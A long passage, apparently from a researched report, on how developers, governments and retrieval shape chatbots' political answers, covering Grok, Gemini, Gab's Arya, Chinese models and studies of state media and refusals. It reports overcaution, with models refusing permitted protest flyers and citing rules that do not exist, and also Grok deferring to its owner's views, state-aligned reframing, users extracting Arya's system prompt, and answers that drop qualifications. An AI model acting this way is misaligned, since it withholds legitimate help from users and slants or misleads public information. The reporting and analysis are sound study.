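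Willison at first suspected the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness. After xAI's statement, he noticed that the instructions it blamed were missing from the prompts it had published, despite its promise of transparency in May. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line after the incident but restored it on 15 July, which suggests it believed its own explanation. Willison also quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could have caused the incident, since small edits don't make other companies' models produce Nazi content.

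The clearest case of the owner changing an answer came in the same week, when a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix this by morning, and the next day Grok named low fertility rates, one of his main concerns. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) discusses the episode with Kate Conger of the New York Times, which had tested how far such changes went.

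The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, the interface that programmers use, and added xAI's past system prompts one at a time. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The business version of Grok, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers. Because the reporters varied the prompt, the test is good evidence that the prompts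 caused the shift.

Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. When Willison asked it whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* mentions another user for whom Grok looked up its own earlier statements instead and chose "Palestine". xAI said on 15 July that the model, having no opinion of its own, had looked for what xAI or Musk thought to align with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

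The problem persisted in November 2025, when Grok ranked Musk above LeBron James for fitness and beside Isaac Newton for intelligence, which Musk blamed on "adversarial prompting". That same month, a writer for the conservative site PJ Media was annoyed that Grok recommended voting for Democrats (*Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots*, 2025).

The recommendations looked very different a year later. On 21 October 2026 a research team called Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races. The team asked three times per race, with web search on, and told the models to give one name without hedging. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok named the Republican in 952 (92%) of the 1,038 answers in which it named a major-party candidate, and GPT named the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%).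 These percentages exclude hundreds of refusals. Of all 1,437 answers per model, Grok chose Republicans in about two-thirds and GPT chose Democrats in about three-quarters.

The consumer apps refused the same question, though Parikh got similar recommendations from them with simple prompts, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The team also noticed that a request to Grok's API included about 1,240 extra tokens that they could neither read nor remove. More than a year after xAI began publishing its prompts, outsiders still couldn't tell whether these tokens were political instructions or just descriptions of Grok's search tools.

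### When tuning fails or overshoots

A chatbot can express views its maker didn't tell it to express. Grok, for example, contradicted Musk for two years. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok gave the most left-wing answers to contentious questions of any major model released by late summer 2025. The July prompts moved many of its answers towards Musk's views and others away from them.

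In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 or of America's founding fathers got images that included Black and Asian people. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google restored the feature six months later, at first only for paying customers.

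Gab slanted its chatbot, Arya, deliberately. In 2024 users got Arya to print its system prompt, which told it to be unbiased but also gave it a list of beliefs, including that the 2020 election was rigged and that climate change is a scam. Even so, Arya's answers to the Brookings quizzes were unstable. A list of beliefs determines a chatbot's answers on the topics it covers, but the answers to many other questions still depend on the model's training and on chance.

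Developers therefore have strong control over the answers they notice and single out, and much weaker control over the rest. Musk could change one of Grok's answers from misinformation to fertility overnight, but he couldn't make Grok conservative by telling it to distrust the media.

The slant in the fertility answer was clearly intended, since the owner announced the change in advance. Google intended the variety in its pictures of people, but the pictures of soldiers were an accident. In the South Africa case, whoever edited the prompt surely intended the result, but xAI did not, if its account is true. Grok's searches for Musk's posts were also an accident, according to xAI.

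The antisemitic posts are harder to classify. xAI probably didn't want them, since it shut down Grok's replies and apologised. But it had already been through one scandal that spring, and a chatbot that mirrors the tone of posts on X will sooner or later mirror an extremist's. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), US lawmakers asked whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs, and what checks xAI had actually added after May. The posts were a foreseen side effect if the tests did show signs, or a preventable accident if xAI hardly tested.

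OpenAI has called the biases in its models "bugs, not features", which may well describe how they arose. But once a company has measured a bias and releases its next model with that bias still in it, the bias is a foreseen side effect.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both cover politics in their published principles. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, describes a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from companies that build on the model, then those from users. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", OpenAI says it wants its models to help users make their own decisions and not to pursue an agenda.

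*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists who can override which rule. An objective point of view is only a default, so a user can ask for a one-sided essay. Users can't lift the ban on targeted manipulation of political views. ChatGPT may therefore write a campaign speech for a general audience, but not a message that exploits a particular group's fears. OpenAI still calls the Model Spec its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026).

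*Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints on request and generally keep its political opinions to itself, as most professionals do with the public. Companies that build on Claude can change these defaults. Anthropic also wants Claude to protect users' independent judgement, because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all towards one view could affect society far more than one person could.

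A model that followed either OpenAI's or Anthropic's document would respond to a question about whether abortion should be legal by setting out the main positions without giving a verdict. The documents differ more in their methods. OpenAI ranks its rules, while Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model to apply them. Explanations cover more situations than rules do, but they make it harder for an outsider to say that an answer broke a rule.

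Critics have found gaps in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi notes that it doesn't settle who must approve changes to it. A commentary on the website of Oxford's AI ethics institute, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, raises the question of how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers investigating the company or users comparing it with competitors. Musk's posts have turned up in Grok 4's searches, which makes this a reasonable worry about any developer.

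A published principle is evidence of what a company wants, but much weaker evidence of what its model does. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution and promises to report the gaps, for example in its system cards. According to *Claude’s Constitution*, a set of notes on the constitution, the company also runs a "Constitutional Adherence" test, which groups the principles under seven themes such as helpfulness and honesty. OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec with prompts that AI systems generate and experts review. Maginative reported in 2025 that the models did better than those of the previous May but could still improve. These results and Claude's high scores for even-handedness suggest that training on written principles largely works, although each company designed the tests and graded its own models.

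Outside tests have produced less favorable results. In the Convovo test, where the prompt demanded that GPT name a candidate, it nearly always named a Democrat. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is objective by default in political conversations and that the test doesn't reflect ordinary use. This is a good defense of GPT naming a candidate at all, since users may override the default, but it doesn't explain why GPT favored Democrats.

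### Why many models lean left

Musk blames the training data for Grok leaning left against his wishes. In July 2025 he wrote that the internet holds far more left-wing nonsense than right-wing nonsense because "the right doesn't write very much" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*). This would also explain why rival companies' models lean left. But the models may also resemble each other for other reasons, such as companies hiring similar raters or, as xAI did, training on a competitor's models.

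Post-training seems to add to models' political lean. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 18 models vote in a simulated US presidential election. The models favored the Democratic nominee, and versions with instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, did so more strongly than base versions. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 using opinion polls. Base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes, while the answers of models trained on human ratings were closer to those of educated, well-off liberals.

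Base models don't reliably answer questions, so these comparisons are less precise than they look. Still, they all show the lean growing after pre-training, which points to the raters, the example answers or the principles. The lean may be unintentional. Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, on collections of true and false statements. The reward models then scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. Either the collections contained an unnoticed slant, or learning to prefer true statements moves a model somewhat to the left on the issues tested.

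Slant can also enter after training. Convovo repeated 30 of its races without web search. GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times and a Republican once, and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat three times. Parikh concludes that GPT's choice is already in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while Grok's depends mostly on what it searches for and which sources it finds. The team also ran all 479 races without search. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in only 43. But that version supplied the candidates' names and parties, so its results don't isolate the effect of search.

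Parikh's reading fits the New York Times result, in which Grok was close to neutral without xAI's public prompts. Parikh's reading doesn't show which stage of training gave GPT its lean, because pre-training and post-training both change the weights. The source of each model's lean affects how easily the company could correct it. xAI could probably remove much of Grok's Republican lean in a day by changing its search settings, whereas OpenAI would have to train its model further or add instructions to counteract what the model has learned.

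## How governments shape the answers

Governments as well as companies shape what chatbots say. A government can forbid some answers by law. It can also fill the web with text that models learn from, make companies nervous, or refuse to buy chatbots it considers biased. Any of these can produce state alignment, meaning that a chatbot's answers match a government's preferences, whatever the cause and whether intended or not.

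A chatbot can agree with a government for good reasons. One that says measles vaccines work agrees with nearly every government, because the evidence is good. Agreement is a problem when the answer would have been different if the government had wanted something else. Showing that requires finding out how the government's preference influenced the answer.

### Four routes to state alignment

Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a leaflet criticising a foreign president. A law may require the developer to block such leaflets, or the model may have learned from newspapers that never criticise him. The developer may have trained the model to avoid anything that is illegal somewhere, or may hope to sell chatbots to his government. The refusal looks the same in all four cases, so identifying the cause requires other evidence.

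| Route | What the government does | Evidence that would identify it | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal command | It orders companies to withhold or include content, and punishes those that don't | A rule that names the content, and refusals that match it in models under that law but not in similar models elsewhere | A company's general caution about politics |
| Text supply | It controls media whose text ends up in training data | Government text in the data, an experiment in which adding such text changes the answers, and the same slant in models from companies it can't command | Honest differences of opinion between speakers of different languages |
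| Developers' caution | It may do nothing beyond having strict laws | Internal policies, or refusals that follow a country's laws even for users outside it | Concern for users' safety |
| Purchase and pressure | It offers contracts or threatens trouble | Contract terms or letters, followed by changes that companies with nothing at stake don't make | Changes the company had already planned |

Government commands can also shape answers through training data. When China's censors enforce a command by deleting criticism from Chinese websites, they also change the text that American companies collect for training.

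### Legal command in China and Turkey

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require chatbots offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. A service that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment. A technical standard from February 2024 set numerical thresholds for testing models. A developer needs at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those used in a test. The developer needs another 500 that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. To comply, a model therefore has to discuss China's political system in terms the regulator accepts, rather than refuse all political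 questions.

Audits have found results consistent with such rules. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused to answer far more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. The difference between the two groups of models was also larger than the difference between asking in Chinese and asking in English. Pan and Xu caution that a comparison at one point in time can't prove that regulation caused the gap between the models.

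Some of the filtering happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to comment on 646 sensitive topics, and sometimes DeepSeek's service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models describe Taiwan's status, cites research in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and carried over to models trained on R1's answers. People who run R1 on their own computers therefore still get a model trained to censor, even without the service's filter.

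Most DeepSeek users would seldom see it refuse a question. Between July and September 2025, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded refusals in only 2.5% of its English answers and 2.7% of its Chinese ones. The refusals clustered on topics such as free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors tolerate much criticism but delete posts that might prompt street protests. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Chinese models' refusals also focus on domestic politics and collective action, but they extend to plain criticism as well. When the user writes in Chinese, many answers deflect, for example by sending the user to official channels.

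A model can also stop refusing and give the official account. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can describe pictures, seven of them Chinese. In their example of reframing, a model calls the 1989 photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square "a military parade". Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while state-aligned descriptions became more common. The four models differed in size, and the newest also in design, so the trend may have several causes. It is consistent with a standard that limits refusals, but the study didn't test that link. The shift also makes the censorship harder to spot, because users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing.

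A model may comply with few political requests only because it is cautious and turns down anything that resembles propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) therefore compares how often each model complies with requests about harmless political claims and with requests about claims critical of China that are common in Western news reports. The gap was less than ten percentage points for ten of the 19 models. *InfoOps Bench* attributes part of the low compliance of the two Chinese companies' models to political censorship.

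Chinese law doesn't give every Chinese model the same outlook. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that Chinese models aimed at users abroad differed from those aimed at users at home. *Do language models favor their home countries?* found that DeepSeek favours China but also rates some Western leaders highly. The law seems to control what models say about particular subjects much more tightly than their general opinions.

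There is strong evidence that China shapes chatbots' answers through law. The rules list the prohibited content, the chatbots' refusals match that list, and refusals are far more common in models subject to the rules. There is no good comparison of the same chatbots before and after the rules took effect in August 2023, and one would be hard to make because the Chinese chatbot industry was only a few months old at the time.

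In July 2025 Grok answered some Turkish users on X with insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and to Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and on 9 July a court ordered a block on around 50 offending posts. Unlike the Chinese rules, which apply before a chatbot reaches the public, the Turkish order removed answers that people had already seen. It did not change the model, though xAI might choose to change Grok to avoid another order.

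### Text that governments control

China could influence American chatbots through the enormous amount of freely available Chinese text it controls, even though it can't order OpenAI or Anthropic to praise the Communist Party. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to test whether this text affects American models. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call this material state-coordinated media.

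The first study looked for copies of these articles in CulturaX, a public training set made from web pages. The researchers split each document into overlapping five-word sequences and scored the overlap between documents from 0 (no shared sequences) to 1 (identical sets). They counted scores of 0.2 or more as matches and found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

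Waight and colleagues found 12 times as many documents containing text copied from state media as documents containing text copied from Chinese Wikipedia. They also report that the 3.1 million documents with state media text are about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia, but that comparison is a little unfair because it counts only pages on Wikipedia's own site. Only 12% of the documents matched to state media came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked every official site would still collect most of the copies.

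OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something very close to the rest. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Their training data therefore very probably included text from state-coordinated media, though this doesn't show that the text changed their answers.

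The third study tested the cause with an experiment. The researchers took Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on one of three sets of documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web pages without the state's text. All versions then got the same post-training in English. A grading model judged whether each version's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original Llama 2's, so 50% would mean no change. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also shifted the answers in that direction, but less.

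When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered "China is a democratic country", but one trained on as many ordinary web pages still answered yes. The effect was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

Because the researchers changed only the training documents, the study shows that the state's articles can cause more favourable answers. It doesn't show how large the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude, because Llama 2 was small and old, and was trained on the state's articles last, when they have the most influence. The researchers got a similar result with Llama 3.1.

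In the fourth study, researchers put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers in translation, without knowing which language the question had been in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects, which is about what guessing would produce. When a model judged the answers, the figure for China rose from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o. The fifth study found the same pattern in questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Party.

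These two studies establish a different cause from the third. Only the language of the question changed, so the language must explain the difference between the answers. The two studies don't show that state media explains the effect of language, because people who write in Chinese might think better of China's government than people who write in English even without propaganda.

The sixth study is purely correlational. It covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Finland. Models answered questions about each country in its own language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its rulers. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the local language. Poverty, culture or the scarcity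 of text in some languages might explain part of this pattern. But the pattern disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so a general difference between languages, such as some being more polite, is unlikely to explain it.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media is the one that fits them all. Yang and colleagues' audit of image models supports their argument. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of a state-aligned description, with an effect in every model, including American and French ones that Chinese law doesn't bind. Government orders to developers and state influence over training text can also have a combined effect. DeepSeek-R1 gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o did on 99% of the questions, in English as well as in Chinese.

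Companies had retired most of the models in the article by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated their tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the findings held. *Cross-National Audit* again shows the link between press freedom and favourable answers, and *Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models reproduced more of the state's phrases.

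That last increase may be partly due to changes in the test. The newer models could write answers up to four times as long, and the researchers now looked for the phrase anywhere in the answer, so longer answers had more chances to contain it. They also instructed the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it. When they repeated the country study, they left out refusals. This matters little for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but a lot for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6%.

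The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots this way. China's propaganda officials were writing for Chinese readers, and the models picked up the propaganda by accident. Governments now have a reason to do this on purpose, and some propaganda networks already publish pages for chatbots to find.

### Caution about other countries' laws

State media can make answers more flattering, but it doesn't obviously explain why an American model would refuse to criticise the king of Thailand in English. The best evidence on such refusals comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, a group of experts who rule on disputes about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, funds the Board through a trust it doesn't control. One of the models tested was Meta's, but the Board says Meta had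 no role in the research.

In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place it named four targets, such as the president or the government as a whole. It sent each model seven requests about each target, making each request five times, in English from an Australian internet address. Of the 14,000 attempts, 13,524 produced answers and the rest failed for technical reasons.

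Two of the seven requests, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, asked for critical material. The models refused 14% of these when the target was in a permissive place and 34% when it was in a restrictive one. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a rate of 45% for China. After the Board adjusted for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive places as for permissive ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the odds are clearly higher for restrictive places, but how much higher is very uncertain.

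The average also hides large differences between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some refusals cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer about the Thai king on the grounds that it couldn't produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which forbid insulting a monarch. Other refusals cited rules that didn't seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes answered that it couldn't write protest flyers about any political leader, yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. As the Board points out, a model's explanation of its refusal is weak evidence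 of the cause, because the model generates that explanation the same way as any other text.

The Board says it can't determine the cause. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, who helped lead the research, thinks companies' failure to check their models could explain many of the effects, without any deliberate censorship. The Associated Press asked several AI companies for a response, but its report, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026), doesn't include one.

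Two of the routes explain the results poorly. Legal command can't be the main reason, because Thai law doesn't govern what Google's model writes for someone in Australia, and Google's smaller model refused none of the requests for critical material. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick against the Turkish authorities, eight months after the court in Ankara had blocked Grok's insults. Text supply doesn't fit much better. If the models had picked up Beijing's view of Xi Jinping from their training text, they should have praised him when the Board asked for their opinion. DeepSeek's models did favour China's leaders. Llama, however, refused all five flyers against Xi, but whenever it answered the opinion questions, it advised users not to support any of the restrictive governments, usually citing human rights.

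Developers' caution is a better explanation. A company that trains its model to avoid legal trouble and "sensitive" subjects may teach it to avoid whatever the web describes as illegal or sensitive, and much of the web describes criticism of the Thai king that way. The results for Taiwan support this explanation. Taiwan protects free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. These refusals don't serve the Chinese government, which would probably welcome a flyer against Taiwan's president. The model seems to have treated Taiwan in general as a sensitive subject. Confirming this would require the companies' training instructions, which aren't public.

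The study has other limits. The main result depends on two prompts and ten places that the Board picked by hand. The Board tested models through developer interfaces with the extra safety filters off, so the chatbots most people use may refuse more or less often. Newer models may also behave differently. On *InfoOps Bench*, Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests about claims critical of China and 70% of those about harmless political claims. The Board's results for older Claude models would suggest the opposite pattern.

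### Do models refuse in order to protect users?

The refusals could instead be meant to protect protesters, since a flyer against the king can put a Thai protester in prison for years. The Board stresses that its requests came from Australia, but a model queried through a programming interface normally receives only the text, which began by announcing a protest in the country concerned. A reasonable person who read "There is a protest in Thailand" would probably assume the flyer was for use there.

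Some of the answers fit this explanation. Models refused to write flyers, which people hand out in the street, more often than limericks. The Board also asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% mentioned "risk" in their reasons, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers for permissive places.

Concern for users' safety may explain some of the refusals about Thailand and Saudi Arabia, but it can't explain the whole pattern. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against President Erdoğan, even though insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of the five flyers against Taiwan's president, although nobody goes to prison there for criticising him. Google's two models also treated the same requests in opposite ways, which would be odd if Google had a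 policy of protecting protesters.

The Board didn't vary the user's location, which would help to show why the model refused. A tester could repeat each request with an added sentence, such as "I live in Brisbane and the protest is outside the embassy here". If the refusals stopped, the model had probably been responding to the danger, but if they continued, it was avoiding the subject.

Refusing is also a poor way to protect anyone. Someone organising a protest in Bangkok knows more about the law than a chatbot could tell them, and may have decided to accept the risk. A chatbot could warn the user about the penalty, suggest ways to stay anonymous and then write the flyer. If it refuses, it gives the Thai government what its law was meant to achieve, and it does the same for governments that would never have found the protester.

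### Purchasing power and pressure in the United States

Governments also influence chatbots' answers as customers. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, an evident reference to the pictures of the founding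 fathers generated by Google's AI.

The order applies only to models the federal government buys, and says that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. A company can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, and usually doesn't have to hand over the model's weights. If the company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

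The White House budget office issued the detailed guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, documents that describe the model, instructions for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance doesn't set a pass mark for neutrality, so agencies judge it mostly from the vendors' own documents and from complaints.

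The federal government has a lot of leverage over AI companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A few weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, which suggests they valued having the government as a customer far more than the immediate income.

Officials can also apply pressure without a contract. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that this might be a deceptive business practice. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy on ideologically distorted answers, though Calvert notes that all but one of its examples were hypothetical.

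It is much harder to show that any of this changed the models. OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025 and Anthropic published its own in November, after the order but before the guidance. The order may have prompted these tests, since companies that expected to have to document their neutrality had a good reason to measure it. But in February, five months before the order, OpenAI had already rewritten its principles to stress intellectual freedom, and critics had complained about left-leaning chatbots for years.

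The answers show little sign of moving towards the administration's views. In 2026, Stray and colleagues still found a liberal lean in most models, and GPT still favoured Democrats in the Convovo test that October. Claude's even-handedness scores rose, but they were already high, and Anthropic had its own reasons to improve them. If the order had an effect, it was probably on what companies measure and publish. The tests also used versions that anyone can buy, so they wouldn't detect it if a company gave federal agencies a different system prompt.

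### Is a demand for neutrality a form of censorship?

Supporters of the American order can argue that it has nothing in common with Chinese censorship. Every buyer specifies what it wants, and an agency has good reason not to give its staff a chatbot that campaigns for a party. A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract and keep its other customers, and citizens can still use any chatbot they like. In China, a company that rejects the rules can't legally offer its chatbot to the public.

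Critics can reply that in both countries the government decides what counts as neutral and has an interest in the result. China's rules also include requirements that sound unobjectionable, such as making answers more accurate and avoiding discrimination. Companies' freedom to turn down a contract matters less when they sell much the same model to everyone, because a change made for the government may reach all users.

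The American order is much better in whom it binds than in what it demands. It binds only companies that sell to the government, they can challenge it in court, and voters can replace the president who signed it. These are real safeguards, but they don't make the order's content neutral. The demand for truthful answers to factual questions doesn't favour any party, as long as the evidence decides what is true. Nor would a demand that a model help both sides equally well. Both differ in kind from a rule that protects the government's opinions.

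The phrase about "dogmas such as DEI" is different because it names only ideas that the president's opponents hold and his supporters don't. If a later president replaced "DEI" with "nationalism", many people who welcomed the original would call the sentence political interference, and they would have a point. Only the safeguards separate this part of the order from a censorship rule. They would become much weaker if agencies insisted on the same changes in the chatbots that companies sell to the public, or if officials judged neutrality by what a chatbot answers about the president.

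## How chatbots select sources and leave things out

A model would have to select what to put in an answer even if no government or developer had slanted it. This process, called curation, involves selecting, ranking, summarising and omitting sources and viewpoints. Newspapers and search engines also curate, but their readers can usually see more of the result.

### A newspaper report, a results page and an answer

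Suppose the resident who asked about rents wants to know how caps have worked elsewhere. A newspaper reporter might interview five people, and an editor decides whose quote comes first. The article carries the reporter's name, and a good one quotes both a landlord and a tenant, so the reader can see that they disagree. Software ranks search results, but one headline might read "Rent caps backfire" and the next "Rent cap kept families in their homes", so she notices the dispute before she opens either page. A chatbot may draw on just as many pages, but it gives her one text in one tone, and she sees the dispute only if the model includes it.

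*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ordinary Google results list similar numbers of sources, with averages of 9.68, 9.24 and 8.75. But of all the sources that appeared in either an AI Overview or the ordinary results, only 18% on average appeared in both. Repeating a search changed the list much less, so chance can't explain the difference between AI Overviews and ordinary results. The lists from AI Overviews and Gemini had the least in common, even though Google runs both on Gemini models.

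The links under a chatbot's answer let users recover some of what they would have seen on a results page, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on them, according to Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026). In Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a representative of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, complains that chatbots also hide the bylines and editorial principles that readers use to hold journalists to account.

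### How retrieval turns many pages into one voice

A chatbot first determines whether to search for sources at all. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting rules. The answers without citations probably came from training alone, and only a third of them were complete.

If the model does search, the wording of its query affects what it finds. "Have rent caps worked?" might become "rent control effect on housing supply", which will find more about construction than about evictions. The language of the search also matters. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other five languages. When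 answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often gave different details.

The software then picks some of the pages on the search engine's list, but it rarely gives the model their full text. A common method is to cut each page into passages and convert the question and each passage into long lists of numbers called vectors. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the question's, which is higher when the vectors are more alike. Only the highest-scoring passages reach the model, so it may receive a paragraph that reports a finding but not the next one, which explains why the finding is doubtful.

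ChatGPT left out a qualification in one of the answers about the news that journalists checked for the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). It wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Its source had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's sentence implied a share of 11%, but the share of investigated events was 86%. Either the software did not pass the figure of 29 to the model, or the model left it out.

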